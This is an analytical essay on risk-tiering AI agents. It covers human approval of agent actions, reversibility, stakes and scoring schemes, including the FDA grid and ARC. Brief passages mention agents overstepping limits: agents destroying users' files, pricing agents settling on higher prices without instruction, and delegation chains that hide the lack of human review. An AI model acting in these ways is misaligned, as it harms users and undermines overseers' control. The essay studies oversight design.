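Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this assumption. Anthropic is an American AI company, and Claude Code is its agent for programmers. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered.

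The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. According to Anthropic's figures, the testers had stopped six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

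Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The paid testers also had little to lose in someone else's test environment, whereas programmers might be more careful with their own files. The blogger Simon Willison accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but notes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

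According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative. They may often do so out of preference rather than caution, but they evidently can object when a request is worth reading.

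Yan's experiment is more favorable to approval. In it, 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected each action, and a second relied on automated review. A third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

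The group with rules blocked the fewest excess actions, roughly 40% by Yan's counts. Automated review blocked about 15 percentage points more and approval of each action about 20 points more, which puts *c* for approval at around 60%, far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. One possible reason is that the participants in these groups faced at most 18 prompts and could compare a plain description of each action with the task in front of them, while a programmer on the fiftieth prompt has to work out what a line of code would do.

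Members of the third group chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the excess actions came back to them as prompts. People had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. An "ask" rule, which later returns the decision to the same person, reduces the number of prompts for other actions but adds no protection of its own.

People also often fail to notice when their own checks have missed a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code that failed visibly, or code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, sometimes after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Automation bias is therefore hard to detect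 by asking reviewers how careful they were. In deployment B, a transfer to the wrong account would be a silent defect because no error would appear on the screen.

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions and finds that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

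The reasons for the interruptions make this less reassuring. The most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users were mostly steering the work rather than stopping something dangerous. Steering is still useful, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites earlier research in which collaboration with people improved agents' performance.

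The study also covers agents that Anthropic's customers have built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these agents' tool calls. Anthropic treats this estimate as an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), probably in part because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps.

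Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because the requirement would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The argument is persuasive for software, where people can test and review a change before releasing it, but Anthropic concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. The argument is much weaker for deployment B, because nobody can interrupt a payment once it has been sent.

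It would be better to require approval only for the few actions that need it. IMDA recommends approval points for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. In Anthropic's data, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. If agents asked about those alone, a person would see one request for every 125 actions and might still read each one carefully at the end of the day. The share would be much higher in a payments department, where most actions are irreversible.

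### When an approval counts

An approval step should count as a safeguard only if the reviewer has the time, competence and information to judge the request, and the power to refuse it.

Lack of time is often the first thing to weaken human review of an agent's actions. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approves requests without much thought because they are "in a rush to deliver something or ...". Another said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of having one. Employers also have an incentive to keep review short, since they usually buy agents to save staff time. If a bank expects a clerk to release 400 transfers a day, it limits how carefully the clerk can check each one, even if its policy requires human oversight.

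Competence means being able to judge the particular output under review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers found code written by agents hard to review, and that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted passed the tests, so relying on tests would miss them. Competence can also fade with disuse. One interviewee, who generates all code with AI, described their coding skills as "getting rusty". A person who is qualified to review an agent's work when a company deploys it may no longer be qualified two years later.

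The reviewer also needs to know what the action will do, and many prompts don't explain it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, based on research on permission prompts, that displaying a request does not ensure that people understand it.

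Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language. This helps, but the explanation can repeat the agent's mistake, and IMDA warns that a model's stated reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. In deployment B, the clerk should see the supplier's original invoice beside the payee and amount, because if the agent misread the invoice, its summary will match the wrong transfer.

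Finally, a reviewer's refusal must be able to stop the action, so the software must hold the action until the reviewer answers. IMDA recommends that agents' actions fail by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. A doctor who only watches a dashboard of past results cannot refuse anything, though COCIR would count this as oversight. The reviewer also needs to be able to refuse without being blamed for the delay, which no technical test can establish.

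An assessor can use approval records to check whether people are reviewing an agent's actions or approving them by reflex. The evidence includes how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. Hsu and colleagues distinguish a tier in which a person approves every material action from a higher one in which the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the deployment moves up to the higher tier, even though the software still requests approval every time.

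IMDA suggests similar measures and warns that a low refusal rate may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping. It may also mean the agent is good, and the records alone don't show which. A better method, from Hsu and colleagues, is to occasionally insert wrong but harmless proposals and count how many the reviewers catch, which measures *c* directly. Nobody has yet established what catch rate is enough, and Hsu and colleagues say the thresholds still need field testing.

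The Utah prescription pilot shows that human approval can be more than a formality. Its doctors disagreed with about 9% of the renewals the agent recommended. However, they had nearly ideal conditions, since the pilot was closely watched and they reviewed one patient's request at a time.

### Authority spread over several agents

Some agents can create other agents and hand work to them. Hsu and colleagues put this in their highest class, A12, because it can extend what the original agent can do. An agent with read-only access can effectively write if it can give a sub-agent write permission. An agent's authority therefore has to include everything it can do by delegating, however many steps that takes.

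IMDA advises that an agent's authority should by default be limited to what the task needs and not be transferable, and that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. If the same limit applies to sub-agents, creating them adds speed and volume but no new kind of action. A coding agent that starts ten read-only helpers to search files would still be in A12, above an agent that wires money. A12 is therefore more useful as a warning to check what the helpers can do than as the highest level of danger.

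Delegation can also hide a lack of human supervision. Feng and colleagues describe a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised agent and so becomes that agent's user. If the specialised agent then asks the chatbot for approval, it appears to have an approver, though no person reviews its request. Feng and colleagues also propose certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate (see "Declaring, checking and revising an agent's class"). A certificate for each agent would not reveal that the only person in the chain left after asking the first question, so an assessor has to look for the last point at which a person could have stopped the action.

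Agents can also do things together that none of them could do alone. Suppose one agent can read customer records but cannot contact anyone outside the bank, while another can send emails but cannot open the records. Each looks fairly safe by itself, but if they can exchange messages, they can send customer records to a stranger. Hsu and colleagues want the bank to describe and test the whole system when, for example, one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

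Banks have long divided tasks among employees for safety, so that the person who prepares a payment cannot also release it. IMDA sees a similar benefit in giving specialised agents separate permissions. But this division protects a bank only if the second employee checks the first one's work. An agent that submits whatever it receives does not provide that check, and two agents built on the same model may well misread an invoice in the same way.

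As a first estimate, an assessor can treat connected agents as a single agent with all their permissions. This will often be too strict. IMDA recommends restricting shared memory and having agents communicate in fixed formats instead of free text. If the record-reading agent can pass on only a case number, the emailing agent has nothing confidential to send. The bank would have to show that the restriction holds before the assessor could rate the pair's authority below their combined permissions.

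Reviewing each agent's permissions can miss risks that arise when agents belong to different organisations. IMDA mentions pricing agents at competing companies, which could observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones without any instruction to collude. Researchers have already studied this in simpler pricing algorithms. A complete list of each agent's permissions would show only the authority to set its own company's prices.

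## Reversibility and affected stakes

An assessor can use a list of permissions to learn what an agent can do. To judge how much a mistake would matter, the assessor also has to find out whether someone can correct it and who would be harmed if no one does.

Hsu and colleagues divide actions into twelve classes, calling drafts fully reversible, messages to customers hard to reverse and wire transfers irreversible. These are sensible defaults, but some of the labels only make sense for an action's effects. For example, they call changes to access permissions irreversible. An administrator can often switch a permission back in seconds, but can't undo what somebody did with the access in the meantime.

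### What it takes to undo an error

Whether an error is reversible depends on who, if anyone, can restore the earlier state, what that costs, and whether somebody notices the error in time.

A company can restore a file from its own backup, but to get a payment back it needs the recipient or the recipient's bank to cooperate. If an agency wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the claimant usually has to appeal to get the decision corrected, and may be ill or not know they can appeal. Hsu and colleagues have banks record whether an action is "reversible without a heavy penalty", but the penalty may fall on someone other than the bank.

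Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends partly on how soon someone notices it, and that depends on people's habits as much as on the software. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days and its agent deletes a folder by mistake. Staff who open that folder every week can still restore it, but staff who open it once a quarter will probably find out too late. A definition of reversibility should therefore include detection. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, defines reversibility in terms of how easily someone can detect, correct or undo what the agent did.

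Reversal can also be technical, legal or practical. Technical reversal means that a system can restore the earlier state. Legal reversal means that somebody has a right to have the error undone. Practical reversal means that the people affected end up roughly where they would have been without the error. The three often differ:

| Error | Technical reversal | Legal reversal | Practical reversal |
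|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Restore the copy | Rarely an issue | Nearly complete, except for work done since the last backup |
| Sending a message to the wrong person | Recall it, if the mail system allows this | Sometimes a duty on the recipient to delete it | Partial, because the recipient may have read it |
| Disclosing personal data | Delete the copies within reach | Often a right to erasure | Poor, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy |
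| Transferring money to the wrong account | Ask the recipient's bank to return it | Usually a claim against the recipient | Depends on whether the recipient still has the money |
| Missing a dose of medicine | Take it late, for some medicines | At most compensation | Anything from complete to none |

A risk tier should depend on whether an error can be reversed in practice. A company that wins a lawsuit over a mistaken transfer gains little if the recipient has spent the money and owns nothing else. If the money went to a supplier the company has paid for ten years, a phone call may be enough to get it back. Both errors are wire transfers, which Hsu and colleagues label irreversible, but an assessor who knows the payees could reasonably rate them differently.

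The missed dose is different because it can result from an agent failing to act. In deployment C, where the agent renews prescriptions without a doctor's review, it might wrongly turn down a renewal, and the patient might find out only when the tablets run out. Missing a day of hay fever tablets causes some sneezing, but missing an epilepsy medicine can cause a seizure. A list of permitted and prohibited actions does not cover this kind of error, so an assessor has to ask separately what happens if the agent does nothing.

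Technical and legal reversal still matter, because they can make practical reversal possible and an assessor can check them in advance. The best check is to attempt a reversal, for instance by restoring a deleted folder and timing it. For agents that act without anyone's approval, Hsu and colleagues want evidence that the system can halt a dangerous action, limit the damage, roll back changes and recover fully.

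European lawmakers have been wary of letting reversibility count in a system's favour. Under Article 7 of the AI Act, before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, it must consider how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed with the available technical solutions. However, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, and only those harms can justify adding a use. Taken literally, the criterion can hardly ever help a provider. This prevents providers from arguing that an appeals process will put everything right, but it also gives them no credit for making errors easier to correct. The Commission must also consider what redress existing law offers, excluding claims for damages. That exclusion seems right, since a payment does not undo an injury.

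Canadian federal departments must rate the reversibility of their automated decisions in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is a bad default for reversibility, because a department that doesn't know how to undo a decision is unlikely to undo it in time.

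### Two agents with the same average loss

Suppose one agent issues small refunds to customers and another makes large transfers to businesses. The company notices errors after three days, when it reconciles its accounts.

| | Refund agent | Transfer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payments per day | 10,000 of $50 | 10 of $50,000 |
| Money paid out per day | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 0.1% |
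| Average number of errors in three days | 300 | 0.03 |
| Average amount misdirected in three days | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Share the company recovers | 90% | 0% |
| Average loss in three days | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Largest loss from one error | $50 | $50,000 |

The refund agent's losses are predictable. If its errors are independent, they will usually cost the company about $1,000 to $2,000 over three days. The transfer agent makes no mistakes in 97% of three-day periods. In the other 3%, the company loses at least $50,000.

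This difference may not matter much to a large company that bears all the losses itself, since each agent costs it about $180,000 a year at these rates. But an average over many payments doesn't reflect the harm if the loss falls on somebody else, such as a small supplier that can't pay its staff because the one payment it was waiting for never arrives.

The company also knows much less about the transfer agent's error rate than about the refund agent's. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, it would need to see about 3,000 transfers in a row without an error, which would take 300 days. The refund agent makes that many payments in a few hours. If the transfer agent's true error rate were 0.5%, the average loss over three days would be $7,500, and the company might not find out for weeks. Simulated transfers can speed this up, but only to the extent that they resemble the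 real ones.

Faster detection also helps much more with the refund agent than with the transfer agent. If the company checks refunds every day instead of every third day, its average loss before it notices a mistake falls from $1,500 to $500. With the transfer agent, the money is already gone when somebody notices, so an earlier check can only prevent later mistakes.

A tier should therefore reflect the largest loss from a single action as well as the average. This puts the transfer agent in the higher tier, where the main duty should be to check each payment before it is sent. With only ten payments a day, a clerk could easily confirm each new account number by phone. If the clerk catches 60% of the errors, roughly the rate for case-by-case approval in Yan's experiment, the average loss falls from $1,500 to $600, but any error that gets through still costs $50,000. To reduce that amount,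 the company has to lower the limit per transfer or hold each payment for a day so that someone can cancel it.

Nobody can carefully read 10,000 refunds a day, so daily reconciliation and an hourly cap on the refund agent's payouts would do more good than reviewing each refund. Hsu and colleagues include such limits on transaction size and speed among the controls a bank can use. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* would put both agents in its top tier because both can execute transactions in full. This is cautious, but the company could not tell from the tier alone which agent needs a check before every payment.

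### What the stakes consist of

Assigning a tier requires considering more than the money in this example. Stakes include how badly an error harms one person, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether they chose to take the risk. Article 7 of the AI Act covers all four, though it combines severity and the number of people in a single criterion.

The severity of a harm is easy to confuse with the number of people it affects. Under *ARC*, a company rates an agent's "blast radius" from a single user, through a team or department, to the whole enterprise or the public. None of its twelve dimensions measures how badly an error could hurt one person. An agent that advises a single patient on insulin doses would get the lowest rating for blast radius, although a wrong dose could kill that patient. Burugupalli and colleagues rate how directly an agent affects patients, with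 direct care and safety-critical actions at the top, but not how many patients it affects. An agent that could give one patient the wrong dose therefore gets the same rating as one that could do so to a thousand.

The same error can do more harm to vulnerable people. A wrong charge of $50 is an annoyance to most bank customers, but it may leave somebody with $40 in their account unable to buy food. The criteria in the AI Act refer to people in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system, for example because of their age, knowledge or economic circumstances. Such people may also find it harder to notice an error, complain about it and wait for the correction. An error that is reversible for most customers can therefore be irreversible for the most vulnerable, and an assessor who considers only the average customer will miss this.

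Whether people chose the risk is a harder criterion to apply. A programmer who lets a coding agent work on their own files without approving each step has accepted that it may damage them, but the customers whose records are on the same computer have not agreed to any risk. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider whether people depend on an outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out of it, as claimants usually can't when an agency automates its decisions. People who do opt in may not know how often the agent is wrong. Choice should probably lower a tier only if the person who accepts the risk understands it, could easily have refused it, and is the only one who bears it.

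### Translating the medical scale

In medical device regulation, IMDRF combines several of these components in one judgement, whether the patient's situation is critical, serious or non-serious. Other fields have no such scale that everybody shares. A translation might look like this:

| Situation | Finance | Public benefits | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | A household can't pay its rent, or a firm can't pay its staff | A claimant loses their only income | A hospital loses power |
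| Serious | A customer can't use an account for a week | A payment arrives a month late, but the claimant has savings | A district loses power for an afternoon |
| Non-serious | A bank charges a wrong fee and refunds it | An office sends the same form twice | A crew inspects a working pump a day late |

The examples are easy enough to rank within each column, but applying the medical scale to finance loses some of what makes it work. A patient with a suspected stroke is in a critical situation before anyone uses the software, so a manufacturer can name the situation in its statement of intended use. Most bank customers are not in a comparable situation until an agent causes one, for example by emptying their account. The possible harm depends largely on the agent's permissions, since an agent with a limit of $100 per payment can do far less damage than the same agent with a limit of $100,000.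 In finance, an assessor would therefore have to know the agent's action authority before judging the situation.

IMDRF's critical situations also combine lasting harm, urgency, fragile patients and little opportunity to spot a mistake. These factors often occur together in medicine but separately in other fields. An agency that wrongly ends a benefit can ruin the claimant, but it usually has weeks to check the decision first. A bank has to accept or decline a card payment almost at once, but a mistake usually just delays a purchase. If both cases are labelled "serious", no one can use that label to decide whether to add a human reviewer, who would be useful for the benefit decision but far too slow for the card payment.

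The medical scale is mainly about individual patients. IMDRF also mentions public health, and one of its examples in the highest category is software that screens for outbreaks of highly contagious pathogens. But the number of people affected is rarely a factor in the medical scale, while it is often the main concern for a power grid or water supply.

Burugupalli and colleagues suggest that companies could replace patient impact with the consequences that matter in another field, such as the integrity of financial reporting, and say that each field would need its own thresholds. Those thresholds would be difficult to set because they require comparing different kinds of harm. A false figure in a company's accounts may cost each of a million investors a few dollars, while a wrong dose may kill one patient, and no clinical definition helps to rank the two.

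Canada has come closest to a working scale for public benefits. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated federal decisions into four levels. In the 2023 version, the effects of a Level I decision are often "reversible and brief", and those of Level IV are often "irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The accompanying questionnaire covers rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and ecosystems, a far broader range than the device regime covers.

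Reversibility and duration don't always suggest the same level. If an agency wrongly stops a benefit for two months, it can later pay the full amount it owes. An official who considers only the payment would call the error reversible and short-term, which suggests Level II. But if the claimant was evicted during those two months, the harm may last for years, which suggests Level III or even IV. The official should rate the effect on the claimant, because the back payment will correct the agency's accounts whether or not the claimant was evicted.

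The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed moving reversibility and duration into the definition itself. Level I would cover decisions with "little to no, easily reversible and brief impacts" on people's rights, health and other interests. This wording makes it clearer that reversibility applies to the effects on people. It doesn't settle which level applies to a decision with severe but brief effects, such as cutting off a family's heating for one winter night.

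The three medical labels could still be useful in other fields if each field defined them by what happens to the people affected, and recorded urgency and the number of people separately. This scale would be less compact than IMDRF's but would hide fewer disagreements.

### Small harms that add up

Classifying agents case by case can also miss the total harm, even if every assessor rates severity correctly. An error that costs one customer $5 looks trivial in each case, but a million such cases cost $5 million. Copies of the same agent may also make the same mistake at the same time. IMDRF noted in 2014 that software can exist in numerous copies outside the manufacturer's control, but the number of copies does not affect a product's category in its grid.

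Shared errors change the risk even when the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 1,000 benefit offices each use a copy of one agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of failing each day. If the copies fail independently, about one office has a problem on an average day, and neighbouring offices can help. If the copies always fail together, all 1,000 offices stop paying benefits on the same day, about once every 1,000 days.

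A shared error could also make the refund agent as dangerous as the transfer agent. If a faulty update makes every refund wrong, the company pays out $1.5 million in error before it notices on the third day. Recovering 90% would still leave it $150,000 short, three times the cost of one wrong transfer. It would probably recover less, because its staff can chase 300 customers but not 30,000. Reversibility therefore depends on how many errors happen at once, and a rating based on a single refund will overstate it.

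Within one organisation, the assessor can classify a deployment by its total exposure, meaning the most harm it could do before somebody notices and stops it. The refund agent could issue 10,000 refunds a day, at $50 each, for three days, so its exposure is $1.5 million. A cap on daily refunds or a faster check would reduce the exposure and could justify a lower tier.

An organisation with many agents also has to look for faults the agents share. Hsu and colleagues point out that a compromised entry in a tool catalogue, or a template that gives agents overly broad credentials, would affect every agent on a platform at once but appear in none of their individual profiles. Under their scheme, if a platform breaches its stated limits, the profiles of all agents built on it become invalid. Their controls for platforms include releasing changes in stages, so that a faulty update reaches only some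 agents before somebody notices.

Neither approach works across organisations. If 500 shops use the same refund agent, each shop sees only its own small losses. Putting every shop in a higher tier because of the other 499 would be unfair and largely pointless, since no shop can do anything about the others. The agent's provider can compare error reports, pause an update and withdraw it everywhere, so the duty to prevent shared errors should fall mainly there. If the fault is in the model, it may affect agents from several providers, which is one reason to keep some duties for the model's developer (see "Whether the model can be left out of the classification").

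Regulators can also account for uses of a system that individual deployers can't see. Under Article 7, the Commission considers how widely a type of system is used or is likely to be used. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests that departments review their assessments more often when a system handles high volumes or affects many clients. More frequent reviews are sensible, but reviewing every year instead of every two years is still too slow to catch an error that spreads within hours.

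One reply to the whole objection is that small harms do not always add up to a large one. A million people who each receive an unnecessary email have not suffered anything comparable to a death. That is true when the harm is spread thinly, but the same people may be harmed repeatedly. If a bank, a landlord and an insurer use agents with the same flaw, all three may turn down the same applicant. Each refusal might count as a minor harm on the assumption that the applicant can go elsewhere, which is false when everyone else makes the same mistake. The Canadian officials proposed in 2024 that the government consider such cumulative effects on individuals and groups when deciding which uses of AI are unacceptable. It seems better to consider them there than when assigning a tier to any one deployment, since none of the three organisations can see the pattern.

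### Reversibility and severity

People working on human rights often treat irreversibility as part of severity. According to the UNGP Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, a guide for companies, any one of three factors can make an impact severe: its gravity, the number of people it affects, or the difficulty of restoring them to their earlier position. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA*, a non-binding method for assessing how AI affects human rights, lists reversibility alongside scale, scope and probability. Most of the schemes for agents also rate reversibility separately.

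There is a good case for treating reversibility as part of severity. A loss recovered the next day is smaller than one that is never recovered. Irreversibility also doesn't matter by itself. An agent that sends a customer a birthday greeting on the wrong day can't undo it, but the mistake doesn't justify a higher risk tier. A separate rating for reversibility also makes it easy to count the same fact twice. An assessor might rate the transfer agent's severity at $50,000 because the company will not get the money back, then add points because transfers are irreversible.

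The argument for rating reversibility separately from severity is that it helps a company choose safeguards. The refund agent and the transfer agent have the same average loss, but the company can correct most refund errors later, while it has to prevent transfer errors beforehand. A single severity score would not show this difference. A company can also change reversibility without changing anything else. If it holds each transfer for 24 hours and reviews it, the agent still pays the same amounts to the same accounts, but the company can stop a mistaken transfer before it goes through.

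The best solution is to record reversibility separately and count it once. An assessor can estimate the harm if nobody corrected the error, then estimate how much of that harm a correction would realistically prevent. The tier should depend on the remaining harm, including what people suffer while they wait for the correction. The assessor should keep both estimates on record so that whoever chooses the safeguards can see whether to invest in preventing errors or correcting them.

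Inherent risk is the risk before counting safeguards, so an assessor should leave reviews, backups and holding periods out of the inherent rating and count them in the residual rating, once somebody has tested that they work. A draft is reversible by nature because a user can edit it whatever the company does, whereas somebody has to maintain backups and holding periods and could switch them off. Burugupalli and colleagues rate reversibility before they count any controls, but they blur this distinction in one of their examples. They rate an agent that analyses patient data as easy to reverse because people can review, reject and rerun its results before using them. Elsewhere they treat human review as a control, and if the reviewers are in a hurry, a wrong result may shape a drug trial before anyone questions it.

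## Combining the dimensions into one tier

Assessors rate an agent's autonomy, action authority, reversibility and stakes separately, but the organisation usually wants one tier that determines which checks apply. The simplest way to combine ratings is a two-axis grid. IMDRF used one in 2014, and the FDA put another up for discussion in August 2026.

### The FDA's two axes

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* came out on 18 August as a discussion paper with questions for the public. One axis of its grid describes what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four steps:

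- **Non-directive:** the software gives information, such as a patient's risk of a future heart problem.
- **Action-directing:** it steers the user towards an action, such as seeking emergency care.
- **Action-taking with supervision:** it acts while a health professional supervises.
- **Fully autonomous:** it acts without a supervisor.

The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences if somebody relies on a wrong output. Risk rises along both axes. Innolitics, a consultancy that builds medical software, repeats some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit is high, even though the software only gives information. The software acts alone both when it prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection and when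 it starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, but the stroke treatment ranks higher because an error would have more severe consequences.

The first axis combines autonomy with action authority. Deployment D, which answers policy questions unsupervised, would be at the lowest step because it only informs. Deployment B, which drafts bank transfers for a clerk to release, would be at the second or third step, although a person approves everything it does. This order seems right, even though neither deployment is a medical device.

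Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which covers the probability and severity of harm. With less oversight, a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The comparison is only partly valid because neither axis includes how often the output is wrong, so an accurate program and an inaccurate one can be in the same cell. That is acceptable if the cell only determines how much testing a product needs, but it is not an estimate of the product's risk.

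The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive by being more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This approach would make it harder for manufacturers to lower a product's position through wording alone. Assessors would still have to judge influence, which proved very difficult with "inform" and "drive".

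The user and the conversation can also affect the risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge an answer, and it raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. A chatbot may also start by giving general information and end up giving instructions. If a tool advises people on how urgently they need care, the FDA would consider errors that understate or overstate the urgency, since sending everyone to hospital also does harm.

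The FDA asks separately how agents' tool use, chains of actions and fewer opportunities for human review should affect testing and oversight. Hall Render notes that agents for documentation or patient outreach may not be medical devices. For agents that are devices, the FDA suggests testing whether the agent plans within safe limits, recognises errors from its tools and stops to involve a person before taking an irreversible action. Reversibility would therefore still matter in testing, even though the grid has no axis for it.

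The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether it has the legal authority for these ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said how the grid relates to device Classes I, II and III, or how much evidence each part of the grid would require. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the responses would inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while. For AI devices in general, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

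### What the comments asked for

The FDA had received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Hardly anyone disputes that oversight should depend on risk, and the American Medical Association has called for that too. People disagree about how to measure the risk and who should be accountable for it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers, model developers and health systems, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on them. It also worries that if a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a product leads to far heavier requirements, manufacturers may design products to avoid the stricter category instead of to reduce risk. The American rule that favoured lists of options over single recommendations created this incentive.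 For similar reasons, the Chamber wants the grid to guide testing and risk management without becoming a second classification system.

The Chamber's proposal for the consequences axis is less convincing. It would have that axis reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before it affects care. But the first axis already includes supervision, so the same reviewer could lower a product's position on both axes. Review may make a wrong insulin dose less likely to reach a patient, but the dose is just as dangerous if it does.

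Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. If they are right, a clinician may be poorly placed to judge the software, and an assessor should be careful about giving much credit for the clinician's supervision.

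The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one population and can bankrupt a small company, whereas monitoring finds failures that nobody could have predicted. Innolitics sells its services to these companies, so it has an interest in a cheaper route to market. Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows some trade-offs like this, but that the agency has been reluctant to make them.

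The trade makes the most sense for products whose errors are frequent, small and correctable, like the refund agent in the previous section. Monitoring would do much less for a product that could kill a patient with one wrong output. To decide which products qualify, the FDA would need to know whether their errors are reversible, and it cannot learn that from their positions on the grid.

### ARC and the highest score

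With more than two dimensions, a grid becomes unwieldy, so several schemes for agents use scores and a formula. Under the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a company rates an agent in four steps:

1. It picks one of the five autonomy levels defined by the user's role, from operator to observer.
2. It scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. Besides autonomy, action authority and reversibility, these include data sensitivity, memory and control over other agents.
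3. It averages the scores and notes the highest one.
4. It assigns the tier. An agent is low risk if every score is 1 and the average is below 1.5. It is medium risk if its highest score is 2 or its average is at least 1.5. It is high risk if any score is 3 or its user is only an observer.

One example in *ARC* is a physical agent, such as a self-driving car or a surgical robot. It scores 3 on autonomy, action authority, blast radius and reversibility, and any one of these scores is enough to put it in the high-risk tier. Its scores across all dimensions total 23, an average of 1.92, so ranking by average would make it look less risky than an agent that mainly calls outside software tools, which averages 2.08.

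Averaging the scores can understate risk, which is a good argument for using the highest score instead. A self-driving car, for example, gets low scores for working within a single system and for not controlling other agents. These scores lower its average but don't make it less dangerous to a pedestrian.

The average never changes the tier, although *ARC* presents averaging as a way to separate low from medium risk. The highest score alone separates them. If every score is 1, the average is 1, so requiring an average below 1.5 adds nothing. If the average is 1.5 or more, at least one score must be 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier.

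The main drawback is that the highest tier can fill up quickly, because every added dimension is another chance to score 3. If an agent had a 10% chance of scoring 3 on each of twelve independent dimensions, it would have a 72% chance of being in the top tier. Scores on real dimensions often rise and fall together, so the share would probably be lower. Still, *ARC* rates four of its seven example agents as high risk and the other three as medium risk, including a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types.

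D would be in the top tier because nobody supervises its answers. The controls for that tier include outside validation, continuous monitoring and reporting to regulators, and the board may also have to approve the agent. These controls are heavy for an agent that looks up an organisation's policies.

*ARC* answers the objection that its rule is too restrictive by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that flagging dangers early helps developers build guardrails. This is persuasive for a property that can cause serious harm by itself, such as the power to injure someone. But autonomy is dangerous only if the agent can do something harmful with it, and the rule would put even an unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator in the top tier.

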